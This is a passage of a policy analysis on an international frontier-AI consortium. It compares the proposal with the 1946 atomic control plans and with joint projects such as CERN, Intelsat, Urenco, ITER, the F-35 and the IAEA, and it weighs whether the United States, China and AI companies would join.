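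Control of supplies could deter default for longer than a sum of money could. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A treaty could require the Netherlands to stop deliveries if auditors found that the project had defaulted. But as a founder, the Netherlands would have its own, larger stake in the profits, which it might not risk to help Ethiopia. The threat would also stop working if the project had stockpiled enough chips or used its AI to design machines of its own.

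States could protect themselves by closing their programmes in stages. A country might first put its chips into storage under inspection, then give them up only after several years of payments. This would give the country some recourse if the money stopped, but would also make it easier to leave the consortium and race to develop its own AI. The other members would have to decide which risk worried them more.

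The promise to respect other countries' sovereignty is harder to secure than the dividend. Patell and Guest consider writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave. If the systems reliably refused to help conquer another country, their owner could not use them to do so. But developers do not yet know how to make refusals reliable. Other governments would also have to confirm that no secret system lacked the rule and that each system would pass it on to its successors.

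By defaulting on its dividend, a project could gain at most the 10% of profits it owed, whereas a state that could dominate the world might gain almost anything by breaking a promise not to. Patell and Guest add that rivals need only enough confidence to make drastic action unattractive until the balance of power changes again. A very rich project might well keep paying because the cost was small and the goodwill useful. But a dividend small enough for the project to pay willingly would probably be too small to persuade China to stop competing.

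## The 1946 plan for an international atomic monopoly

Governments have seriously negotiated over an exclusive project once before. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The Soviet Union refused, and within three years it had its own bomb.

The plan began when a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity agency, chaired the group, which also included three business executives and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, Oppenheimer did the most to shape the group's work, which is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal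 report.

### Why inspectors were not enough

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected the obvious first idea, a treaty banning atomic weapons with inspectors to enforce it.

The main difficulty in controlling atomic energy was that a power programme and a bomb programme share most of their steps. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that many plans for atomic control started from this overlap. A country could legally mine uranium and run a reactor, then divert the plutonium it produced. Inspectors would have to guess the owners' intentions, and other countries would have to trust that they had guessed right.

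Inspection would also be enormous and unpleasant work. Guarding a single uranium-separation plant would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would question employees of every rank as well as check the instruments. They would also need to keep track of scientists and probably students. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that good physicists would make a career of looking for bad faith. Without them, the inspectors would soon fall behind the science and be unable to search sensibly for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

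The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. The Authority would own or lease the uranium mines and run the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. This would make inspection much simpler, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would break the treaty, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore.

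Inspection would continue on a smaller scale. The Authority could choose plant designs that were easy to audit and leave some ore in the ground because it would be hard to track. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government concerned to let the Authority in.

### Sorting dangerous work from safe work

A country that wants a bomb has to solve three problems: obtaining raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that explodes), and building the weapon. Barnard and colleagues classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of these problems, even if the country was far from solving the others.

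| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority | No bomb is possible without uranium, and thorium can supplement it |
| Separating uranium-235 and making plutonium | The Authority | These plants produce the explosive |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | The Authority has to recognise new dangers |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | Tracers are no help in making a bomb |
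| Running small research reactors | Countries and private bodies, with a licence | The reactors hold and make too little material |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Countries and private bodies, with a licence and more supervision | Turning the fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |

Denatured fuel contains an added material that makes it unsuitable for a bomb. A country could remove that material, but only with a complex plant and skilled engineers. The safe reactors would also depend on the dangerous ones for fuel. The dangerous reactors would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt the safe ones generated, so roughly half of all nuclear power would belong to the Authority.

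The government published the report on 28 March, and doubts about denaturing arose almost at once. By 9 April the head of the Manhattan Project had called leading scientists together to assess how much safety denaturing provided, according to the US State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). In June the American delegate told the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated that safety.

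Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to have its own laboratories partly because they expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move. Only people working at the front of the field would notice that a safe activity had become dangerous, so the Authority would study even atomic explosives. Research would also help it recruit, since a growing science would attract better people than police work, which they compared to enforcing Prohibition. Engineers who visited a national reactor to give advice would learn more about it than an inspector with a checklist.

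This is probably the best argument from the 1946 plan for choosing MAGIC over a body that only inspects. A body that enforced a compute limit without doing frontier research might not realise that a new algorithm had made smaller training runs dangerous. However, MAGIC's own research would produce knowledge that could leak.

### What would happen if the plan collapsed

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the host country's army, so Barnard and colleagues wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries. If one country seized those on its soil, the others could take over their own and would not be far behind. The plan thus relied heavily on every country's ability to rearm, and much of its value lay in the warning that a seizure would give.

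The United States had all the bombs and large plants, so it was far from this balance and would reach it in stages. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then production plants, and only later research on explosives. The United States would disclose its secrets in the same order. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to one year.

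The committee thought this acceptable partly because the American monopoly could not last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two committee members who had led American wartime science, had earlier expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that their country would be in "a favorable position" if the plan broke down at any point in the transition. The committee added in its covering letter that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date.

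### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, in the speech now called *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority and most of its functions but made punishment central to the scheme.

The treaty would list crimes, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and fix a penalty for each. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed. Baruch insisted that none of these five countries should be able to use this veto to protect a country that broke the treaty.

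He reasoned that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb. Once the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants across countries would reassure those that feared an American advantage, but it would also give other countries less warning before a government had a bomb.

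In the original design, if one country seized the atomic plants on its territory, other countries could respond by taking over the plants on theirs, and no vote could stop them. Baruch wanted the United Nations to respond together, so it mattered who could veto a response. But even without a veto, punishing the Soviet Union severely enough to stop it might have meant war. *Time*'s "Faces to the Sun" reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

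Baruch was also more explicit about the order of steps. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its full technical knowledge only when the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order in his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months. They would have six months to pass laws punishing violators, according to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, held by the National Library of New Zealand.

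Each government would thus punish offenders within its own borders. The obvious objection is that the most likely offender was a government. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* records that in July the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, reminded the commission of earlier weapons bans that had failed. Some 30 countries had signed a 1925 agreement against using gas and bacteria in war, but all the major powers had continued to study both.

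Gromyko replied in August that the Security Council could impose sanctions, which would have left the veto in place. He thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because it could not guarantee peace if countries did not want to cooperate. He also objected to being told to accept the American plan or have no treaty, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

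Baruch submitted his draft of the commission's conclusions on 5 December. The commission had to report to the Security Council by 31 December, as Gromyko (1946) told Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. On 30 December ten of its twelve members approved the main principles of the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had little practical effect because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

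In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to accept periodic inspections of national plants, though it still rejected international ownership. The plan was effectively dead by early 1947, according to a US Energy Department history, though debate continued into 1948. When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, they made it an inspection body and left the mines and plants under national control.

### Three explanations of the failure

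Critics of the American position blame the order of steps. The Authority would have taken over uranium at the beginning, which could have stopped the Soviet bomb programme years before the United States had to give up anything comparable. Suppose Soviet leaders expected to have a bomb in four years working alone. If they stopped work to join the plan and it collapsed after three years, they might have to start again and wait seven years in total, while the United States had bombs throughout.

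Official American documents support this explanation, because they present the lasting advantage as a merit of the plan. Soviet diplomats noticed this, and United Nations records of a later General Assembly debate show one speaker complaining that the Soviet representative had again quoted the Acheson committee's letter out of context. The order of steps was still in dispute in November 1948. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises Soviet instructions from that month, which say that quotas for atomic production would be useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

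But Gromyko's sequence would have shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within three months with no reliable way to find out whether anyone else was building one. It would have kept its scientists and some of its plants, so it could have started again faster than most countries, but Truman was unwilling to rely on that. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he refused to give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not make its own.

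Other accounts put more weight on Soviet objections to any plan of this kind. Such a plan would have admitted foreigners to a closed country and given control of a major industry to an organisation in which the Soviet Union would usually be outvoted. The ten votes for Baruch's plan suggest that the fear of being outvoted was realistic. Even if the plan had succeeded completely, American scientists would have had practical experience of bomb-making that their Soviet colleagues lacked.

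Papers from Stalin's personal files give some support to this view. According to a Digital Archive summary accompanying work by the historian David Holloway, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. In November 1946 Molotov did propose adding an international control body to the Soviet offer, though the Security Council would have set it up. Most of the papers date from the last three months of 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, so they are weaker evidence of why Stalin rejected the American plan in June.

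The third explanation is general mistrust. The OSTI history notes that Washington saw the bomb as a necessary deterrent because the United States was rapidly shrinking its conventional forces while Soviet troops remained in Europe. Neither government behaved as though it expected a treaty. The Soviet Union continued its crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, while the commission was meeting.

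These explanations are compatible. The dispute over the order of steps is the best documented, because both governments put their positions in writing. It was hard to settle because neither trusted the other to complete its part. It is much less clear whether a better American offer would have succeeded, since Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms.

### How AI differs

Rendall and colleagues cite the 1946 plans as precedents for an international monopoly on advanced AI, but do not compare the two cases in detail. The table gives the main differences.

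| | Atomic energy in 1946 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Uranium, which had few other uses | Advanced chips, which have many other uses |
| Ease of copying | Someone with the design still needs material and plants | Someone with the weights has the finished model |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Leading states | The United States, with some help from Britain and Canada | The United States and China |
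| Finished product | The United States had bombs | Nobody has superintelligence |

**Physical bottlenecks.** Like uranium, AI chips come from few places, and dangerous work needs a lot of them. But uranium had so little commercial use in 1946 that an international body could have taken all of it without much disruption, whereas companies and governments use AI chips for many ordinary purposes. Under MAGIC, a large training run outside the project would be illegal whatever its purpose, but the data centre running it would usually be legal. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what the chips were doing, which is much like checking a legal reactor for diverted plutonium.

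To copy the atomic plan more closely, a project would have to own the chips or at least the large data centres. Multi-sovereign deterrence, which would move most frontier computing into international facilities, comes closest. Even then, better algorithms could remove the need for so much computing power, whereas a bomb would always physically require uranium or something made with it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead.

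**Ease of copying.** A country that knew everything about the bomb still needed years of industrial work to build one. Barnard and colleagues could therefore plan for a world with no atomic secrets, which they considered the firmest basis for security. An AI project could not be nearly as open, because anyone with suitable chips could use its methods and weights.

This also makes a strategic balance harder to arrange. Giving each major member a copy of the model would resemble giving each one a plutonium plant, but a member that seized its copy might gain an advantage in days, whereas Baruch expected up to 12 months' warning. A country that built its first bomb a year after its rival would still have a deterrent, but a year's lead in AI could be decisive if AI improved itself quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that other analysts expect spying to erase such a lead.

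The American government owned its bomb plants, even where companies operated them, so it could offer them to the United Nations without buying out shareholders. Private companies own today's leading AI models, so it could not do the same with them. AI also has far more developers than the bomb had in 1946. A 2020 survey by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum, cited by Rendall and colleagues, found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, though most could not afford frontier training.

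Under the 1946 plan, the Soviet Union would have had to trust the United States, the only country that had atomic weapons. The United States and China are much closer in AI, so they could give up similar things at the same time. Each could also hurt the other by leaving an agreement, which gives both a reason to keep their promises. But a close race also gives each a reason to think it might win.

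Nobody has a superintelligence to surrender yet, so governments could avoid the worst quarrel of 1946 by agreeing before anyone builds one. They would still have to decide what to do about existing models. If American companies kept models stronger than China's until the joint project was working, China could object much as Gromyko did.

In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended an approach closer to the American one of 1946. He wanted the United States to win a healthy lead, then use it to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. They point out that China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington would then have to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power. They also doubt it because the United States had a complete atomic monopoly in 1946 and still could not persuade the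 Soviet Union to sign.

Negotiating early also has a drawback. By 1946 governments had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but governments considering an AI treaty would have to give up valuable work to prevent a disaster that, as Rendall and colleagues warn, many policymakers are likely to dismiss as science fiction.

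## Joint projects that were built

Governments failed to agree on joint ownership of atomic energy in 1946, but they have since built laboratories, satellites, uranium plants and aircraft together. Supporters of a joint AI project usually have one of these in mind. CERN is the most popular comparison, while Forethought prefers Intelsat and Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter programme. Urenco, which enriches uranium, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, are cited less often but offer more evidence about keeping secrets and dividing work. The IAEA is a useful contrast because it inspects reactors but does not develop them.

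The table covers only projects that governments agreed on and kept going. Other schemes collapsed during negotiations, so the table is a poor guide to how often joint projects succeed.

| Project | Founding agreement | First working result | Founding members | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1953 | First accelerator, 1957 | 12 | One vote per state |
| Intelsat | 1964 | First satellite, April 1965 | 15 signed on the first day | Votes in proportion to investment; major decisions needed a larger majority |
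| Urenco | 1970 | Pilot plants, early 1970s | 3 | Unanimity among the three governments |
| F-35 | 2001 | First flight, December 2006 | The United States and eight partners by 2002 | The United States leads; partners sit on a steering board |
| ITER | 2006 | None yet; research planned for 2034 | 7 | Unanimity on the most important matters |
| IAEA | 1956 | First inspections, early 1960s | More than 50 in its first year | One vote per state; two-thirds majority for some decisions |

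### CERN: equal votes and open science

Twelve European states signed CERN's convention in 1953. They wanted particle accelerators, which drive tiny particles to very high speeds and smash them together, but no state could afford to match the American ones on its own.

Each member pays according to its national income but has one vote. In 2022 Germany supplied about 20% of the budget and had one of the 23 votes. The governing council can take most decisions by simple majority, though it tries to get close to unanimity. About half the budget goes to contracts with companies in the member states.

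CERN's rich members can accept equal votes because being outvoted does them little harm. The convention limits CERN to "pure scientific and fundamental" research, bars it from military work and requires it to make its results available. Some early supporters also wanted a nuclear reactor, but governments kept reactors, which had military and commercial value, under national control. The founders made agreement easier by leaving out the technology they most wanted to control, but a joint AI project would have to start with technology of that kind.

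CERN publishes its results, so it has little for spies to steal. Of the 11,175 scientists who used it in 2021, 1,757 came from the United States, which is not a member. CERN also never tried to stop competitors. West Germany opened its own accelerator laboratory in 1959, and the United States continued to build its own.

CERN is a better precedent for reviewing a risky experiment. Before its largest accelerator started up in 2008, some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN had panels of scientists study such dangers in 2003 and 2008, and both concluded that there was none. Although CERN chose the panels, outsiders could check their main argument that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with even more energy for billions of years without destroying it. Developers of superintelligence would have no such natural experiment to rely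 on.

Darryl Wright, who examined the CERN comparison for a course on AI governance, warns that it may give people a false sense that they know how to build such an organisation for AI. CERN's pace is one reason for caution, since four years passed between its convention and its first accelerator. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could match a given AI system with 1/81 of the computation after four years. A compute limit meant to protect an AI laboratory built at CERN's pace would therefore weaken badly before the laboratory produced anything.

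### Intelsat: shared ownership under American control

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a worldwide system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) explains that he wanted a quick success in the space race and more influence in developing countries. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, but its medium-altitude satellites would have needed expensive ground stations, and the system would mainly have served rich countries.

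Congress created a separate private company, Comsat, to build a system with other countries using geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can serve a wide area with simpler ground stations. AT&T's technology was better developed and would probably have been quicker to build, but the joint project let the government choose a slower design that served its aims better. An AI consortium might likewise choose a design that is slower to build but easier to check. However, the American government owned all the country's launch rockets and had paid for much of the early satellite research, and it has no comparable control over today's leading AI models.

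Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) counts 15 signatories to the interim agreement on 20 August 1964, and says 11 of the signatures took effect at once. The treaty, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), estimates the cost at $200 million and gives each member a quota that sets its payments, ownership share and votes. The United States had 61% and would pay $122 million. Britain had the second-largest quota at 8.4%, or $16.8 million, and Vatican City had 0.05%, or $100,000.

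Members were supposed to seek unanimity and usually reached it. If they could not, an ordinary decision needed a simple majority, which the United States had by itself. For 14 kinds of important decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points, which at the start meant 73.5% of all votes. The United States therefore needed support from some other members for these decisions, while the others, who then had 39% between them, could not pass any decision without it.

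Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5% of the votes, so the United States also needed European votes to reach the required margin of 12.5 points. But after members had argued for 60 days about the design, budget, contracts or launches of the first satellites, the required margin dropped to 8.5 points, and the United States could go ahead with those three countries even if all the Europeans objected.

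New members could receive at most 17% of the votes, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61%, or 50.6%. MacAskill and Hadshar give the starting share as 60.1%, which is probably a mistake, because 83% of that would be slightly less than half. The 52% that Forethought would give the United States in Intelsat for AGI is close to the original Intelsat's 50.6% minimum.

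### How Intelsat moved so quickly

Comsat ordered Intelsat's first satellite before anyone signed the agreement. Intelsat launched it less than eight months after the signing but nearly four years after Kennedy's announcement, so the shorter interval understates how long joint development took. Under the agreement, Intelsat was to achieve global coverage in late 1967, but it did not do so until 1969.

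Even so, the negotiations were quick. The United States left out the United Nations, partly because it expected the Soviet Union to delay matters there and developing countries to demand equal votes. The European governments negotiated as a group. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but they knew they lacked the technology.

America's allies would have a stronger position in talks on AI, because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill and Hadshar think this makes a joint project more worthwhile for the United States but might also slow the talks. They add that AI will probably matter far more to armies than communications satellites did. Even with satellites, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems.

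The United States also got a fast agreement by postponing the hardest questions. Members promised to negotiate permanent rules and hoped to have them in force by 1 January 1970, but the interim rules, with their American majority, stayed in force until February 1973. If Intelsat for AGI copied this arrangement, its interim rules would continue when members missed their deadline, but the United States would have a reason to drag out the talks.

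The permanent rules reduced American control. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) limited each governing board member to 40% of the votes. An important decision could pass with two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least four board members, or with the support of all but three board members, however few votes they had. On a board of 20, the United States could therefore lose even if two other members sided with it. Comsat had given up its role as manager by 1979.

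This is encouraging evidence that a leading country can keep a promise to share power later. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the United States had already used its early control to choose the kind of satellite. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States might be less willing to make the same agreement if its lead in AI were growing.

Intelsat's members gained access to satellites and a return on their investment, but American industry gained most from building the system. The interim rules gave contracts to the best bid and spread them among members only when bids were comparable. By 1972 the United States was supplying 52% of Intelsat's capital, while Intelsat was spending 92% of its money there. All members could use inventions from these contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat equipment, and the contracts excluded launch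 technology. A joint AI project could also limit members' use of its inventions to the project itself, though this would be harder to enforce for a training method that an engineer could remember and use elsewhere.

### Urenco: a dangerous technology and a famous theft

Urenco's work is much closer than CERN's to the kind of danger that worries supporters of MAGIC. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235. Similar machines can make fuel for power stations or, with many more passes, material for a bomb.

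Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing centrifuges in the 1960s and agreed to combine this work under the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. Pilot plants were running in the Netherlands and Britain within a few years. A committee of the three governments supervises the project and must decide unanimously, so each government can stop the technology from going to a country it distrusts. The treaty also forbids the joint plants to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

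The partnership made commercial sense for all three. Urenco now has roughly 30% of the world's enrichment capacity, but it never had a monopoly. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own plants, and France led a competing European project that used a different method.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. He helped translate secret German centrifuge documents and visited the plant at Almelo. His employer grew suspicious and moved him to less sensitive work in 1975, but he left for Pakistan that December with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan used them to build its own centrifuges and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

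Khan obtained German secrets through a Dutch subcontractor. Even under a treaty among trusted allies, each country's security depended on the worst-protected company in the partnership. Khan still needed years of industrial work to use the designs, whereas someone who stole model weights would not need that work to use them.

In later deals, Urenco supplied its centrifuges as "black boxes" to new American and French plants, which began enriching uranium in 2010 and 2011. The plants' operators could enrich uranium but could not see how the machines worked. Access to an AI model through a controlled service works similarly but is easier to cut off.

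### ITER: a fair division of work, and long delays

ITER, a fusion reactor, is probably the best evidence that rivals can build something together. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed joint work on fusion to President Ronald Reagan in 1985. In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build the reactor. Russia has remained a member and kept delivering parts since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

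The European Union contributes about 45% of ITER's construction cost and each of the other members about 9%. Members supply most of this as finished components instead of cash because each wants its own industry to learn how to make them. South Korean and European companies, for instance, built different sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel. In 2022 ITER announced that the edges of some sections did not match the design closely enough to weld and that cooling pipes elsewhere had cracked. An outside review in 2013 had already criticised the project's slow decisions and weak central management.

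In 2006 ITER's members expected to build the fusion reactor for roughly €5 billion and start it in about ten years. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research starts in 2034, and cost estimates now exceed €20 billion. Fusion is difficult for any organisation, so dividing up the work explains only part of the delay.

An AI project could avoid some of this trouble because chips of the same type are interchangeable, so members could contribute chips or money without each designing a different part of the model. But if members insisted on giving work to their own companies, as ITER's did, the project might end up with software that did not fit together and contractors it could not easily replace.

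ITER has few secrets to protect, and members can use the intellectual property it generates. They also run their own fusion experiments, and private companies are trying to build working reactors first. The members can tolerate this because nobody expects fusion to give one country a sudden advantage. AI might, so the cooperation of China, Russia and the United States on ITER is weak evidence that they would share a frontier AI laboratory.

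### The F-35: partners without control

The F-35 programme pooled money and industrial work to develop a stealth fighter. Britain put about $2 billion into development, Italy about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey paid between about $125 million and $175 million each. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, won the development contract in 2001. The aircraft first flew in 2006, but the first American squadron was not ready for combat until 2015.

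Partners gained aircraft, and their companies gained work that they had to compete for. British companies make about 15% of each aircraft by value. The United States kept control of the most sensitive technology. In 2009 an American official said that no partner, including Britain, would receive the source code for the aircraft's software. Britain had wanted enough access to maintain and change its aircraft without asking permission.

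Turkey had spent more than $1 billion on the F-35 programme, and its companies made hundreds of parts for the aircraft. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, which American officials feared could collect data on the F-35. Turkey never received the aircraft it had ordered. The removal shows that a leading country can punish a partner by withdrawing benefits, even when replacing the partner's suppliers is expensive. It also gives reason to doubt Belfield's hope that allies in a similar AI partnership could protect themselves by threatening to leave.

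Tight American control of the F-35's software did not protect every company that worked on the aircraft, and outsiders still obtained information about it. In 2016 a Chinese businessman pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal American military data, including F-35 files. That year a hacker also copied about 30 gigabytes of sensitive but unclassified data, some of it about the F-35, from a small Australian subcontractor.

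None of the partners promised to give up other fighters. Britain and Italy were already building the Typhoon with Germany and Spain, and they are now developing another fighter with Japan.

### The IAEA: inspection without joint development

The IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully, such as in radiotherapy for cancer, and checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its laboratories analyse samples and do practical research, but it has never tried to build better reactors than its members do.

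Inspection became a worldwide system after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. The system has had serious failures. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside the sites they regularly visited. The agency then persuaded many countries to accept wider inspections.

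The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report warned that an agency that only inspected would fail to attract good scientists and fall behind. The IAEA has lasted for decades without a joint development programme, which is some evidence against that prediction. But the basic ways of making bomb material have changed slowly, so inspectors have had time to catch up. An AI inspectorate might need far closer contact with frontier research to know what to look for.

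### How close any of them came to a ban on rivals

None of the five projects combined joint development of a strategic technology with an effective ban on national programmes. West Germany came near to this by renouncing nuclear weapons while taking an equal part in Urenco, though Britain, another member, kept its own weapons. But West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, long before Urenco existed, and it relied on American protection. A share in the centrifuges may have made the promise easier to accept, but it cannot have been the original reason for it.

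Intelsat came closest to excluding rivals, with a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. The 1964 agreement mentions a "single" global commercial system only in its preamble, and none of its articles forbids members to build another. Rein and Frank (1989) nevertheless conclude in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* that the United States essentially got every member to agree not to authorise competing satellites. Rein was a State Department official while members were completing the permanent agreement.

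The United States also restrained its own companies. Under the law that created Comsat, regulators could approve another international satellite system only for special government needs or if the national interest required it. They made American telephone companies use one satellite circuit for every undersea cable circuit, which guaranteed customers for Intelsat even when cables were cheaper.

Washington could restrain other countries by controlling access to American rockets. In 1967 it decided that it might refuse satellite technology, export licences or launches to countries that planned to use them against the single system (Rostow, 1967, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*).

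France and Germany designed two satellites called Symphonie to compete with Intelsat, but Europe's own rocket programme failed and they had to ask NASA to launch them. NASA did so in 1974 and 1975 on condition that their owners used them only for experimental and humanitarian purposes, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* confirms that the United States forbade any commercial use.

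The restriction worked on Symphonie, but it also gave European governments another reason to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Controls on AI chips could similarly hold back a rival for years while encouraging it to build a chip industry that outsiders could not control.

Exceptions were also a problem, because American officials worried that launching a satellite for Canada's domestic telephone calls would make it hard to refuse a regional system for Europe. The restrictions never covered military satellites, whereas MAGIC's ban would cover military AI. The United States kept a separate defence system and encouraged selected allies to use it instead of building their own. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat in this period and in 1971 set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small.

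The permanent agreement weakened the restraint further. A member planning its own international system had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid technical interference and "significant economic harm" to the shared system. Intelsat's assembly of member states then had six months to respond, but it could only make recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt from consultation.

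The United States eventually abandoned its own policy of protecting Intelsat from competition. In 1981 it still allowed American satellites to carry calls to nearby countries only where Intelsat could not provide the service or would be clearly uneconomical. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan determined that separate international systems were "required in the national interest". Regulators dropped the rule on cables and satellites in 1988. By then Intelsat had 114 member countries, many of which depended on it, but the agreement gave them no power to stop American companies from competing with it.

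## Whether governments and companies would join

Intelsat kept its near-monopoly only while the United States supported it. An exclusive AI project would depend on more parties. The United States and China could each defeat it by staying out. It would also depend on the leading companies, which own the strongest models and employ most of the people who can build them, and on a few other states, which make machines and materials that advanced chips require.

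| Party | What it would give up | What it might gain | If it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its companies' freedom to build frontier AI, and some control over its use | Allies' money, scientists and chip supplies; less risk of a disaster | The project would lack the leading developers |
| China | A national frontier programme close behind the American one | Advanced chips, access to the models, protection against American dominance | The United States would fear losing a race |
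| Leading companies | Their independence and much of their expected profit | Contracts, and relief from competition | Governments would have to compel them |
| Chip-supplying states | Sales to countries outside the project | A say over a technology they help to make | Restrictions on outsiders would leak |

### What might persuade the United States and China

Forethought lists several reasons for the United States to share a project instead of building AGI alone. Allies would pay part of the cost. Their scientists might be unwilling to help build AI that left the United States wholly dominant, but would work on a shared project. Talented Americans who disliked a purely government project might also join a shared one, and might accept stricter security to do so. Allies could also give the project priority for advanced chips, refuse to supply countries outside it, and press chipmakers to expand.

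The United States can already get some of this without sharing control. On 16 November 2026 it announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres abroad. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, but MAGIC might need an American licence to equip a laboratory in Singapore, its suggested home.

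Forethought thinks the United States' decision would depend on what its leaders expected from AI. If they thought it would matter about as much as electricity or the internet, the main attraction would be sharing the cost. They would accept much larger sacrifices if they thought that algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, or that the economy might start doubling every year. Forethought considers an international project more likely if leaders expect such rapid progress, but thinks they are more likely to expect the smaller effect. Leaders who expected rapid progress might be more tempted to keep the results for their own country.

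China's best reason to join Intelsat for AGI would probably be the right of members to buy frontier chips, which the United States is reluctant to sell to China. HeadTopics reports that President Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. By then, access to them would be a weak reason for China to sign a treaty.

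### Whether the threats are credible

Other countries could also put pressure on the United States. Forethought's list of possible threats includes withholding chipmaking equipment or selling it to China, banning their citizens from working on American AI, and closing their markets to American AI products. Countries could also start a rival programme, and some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war.

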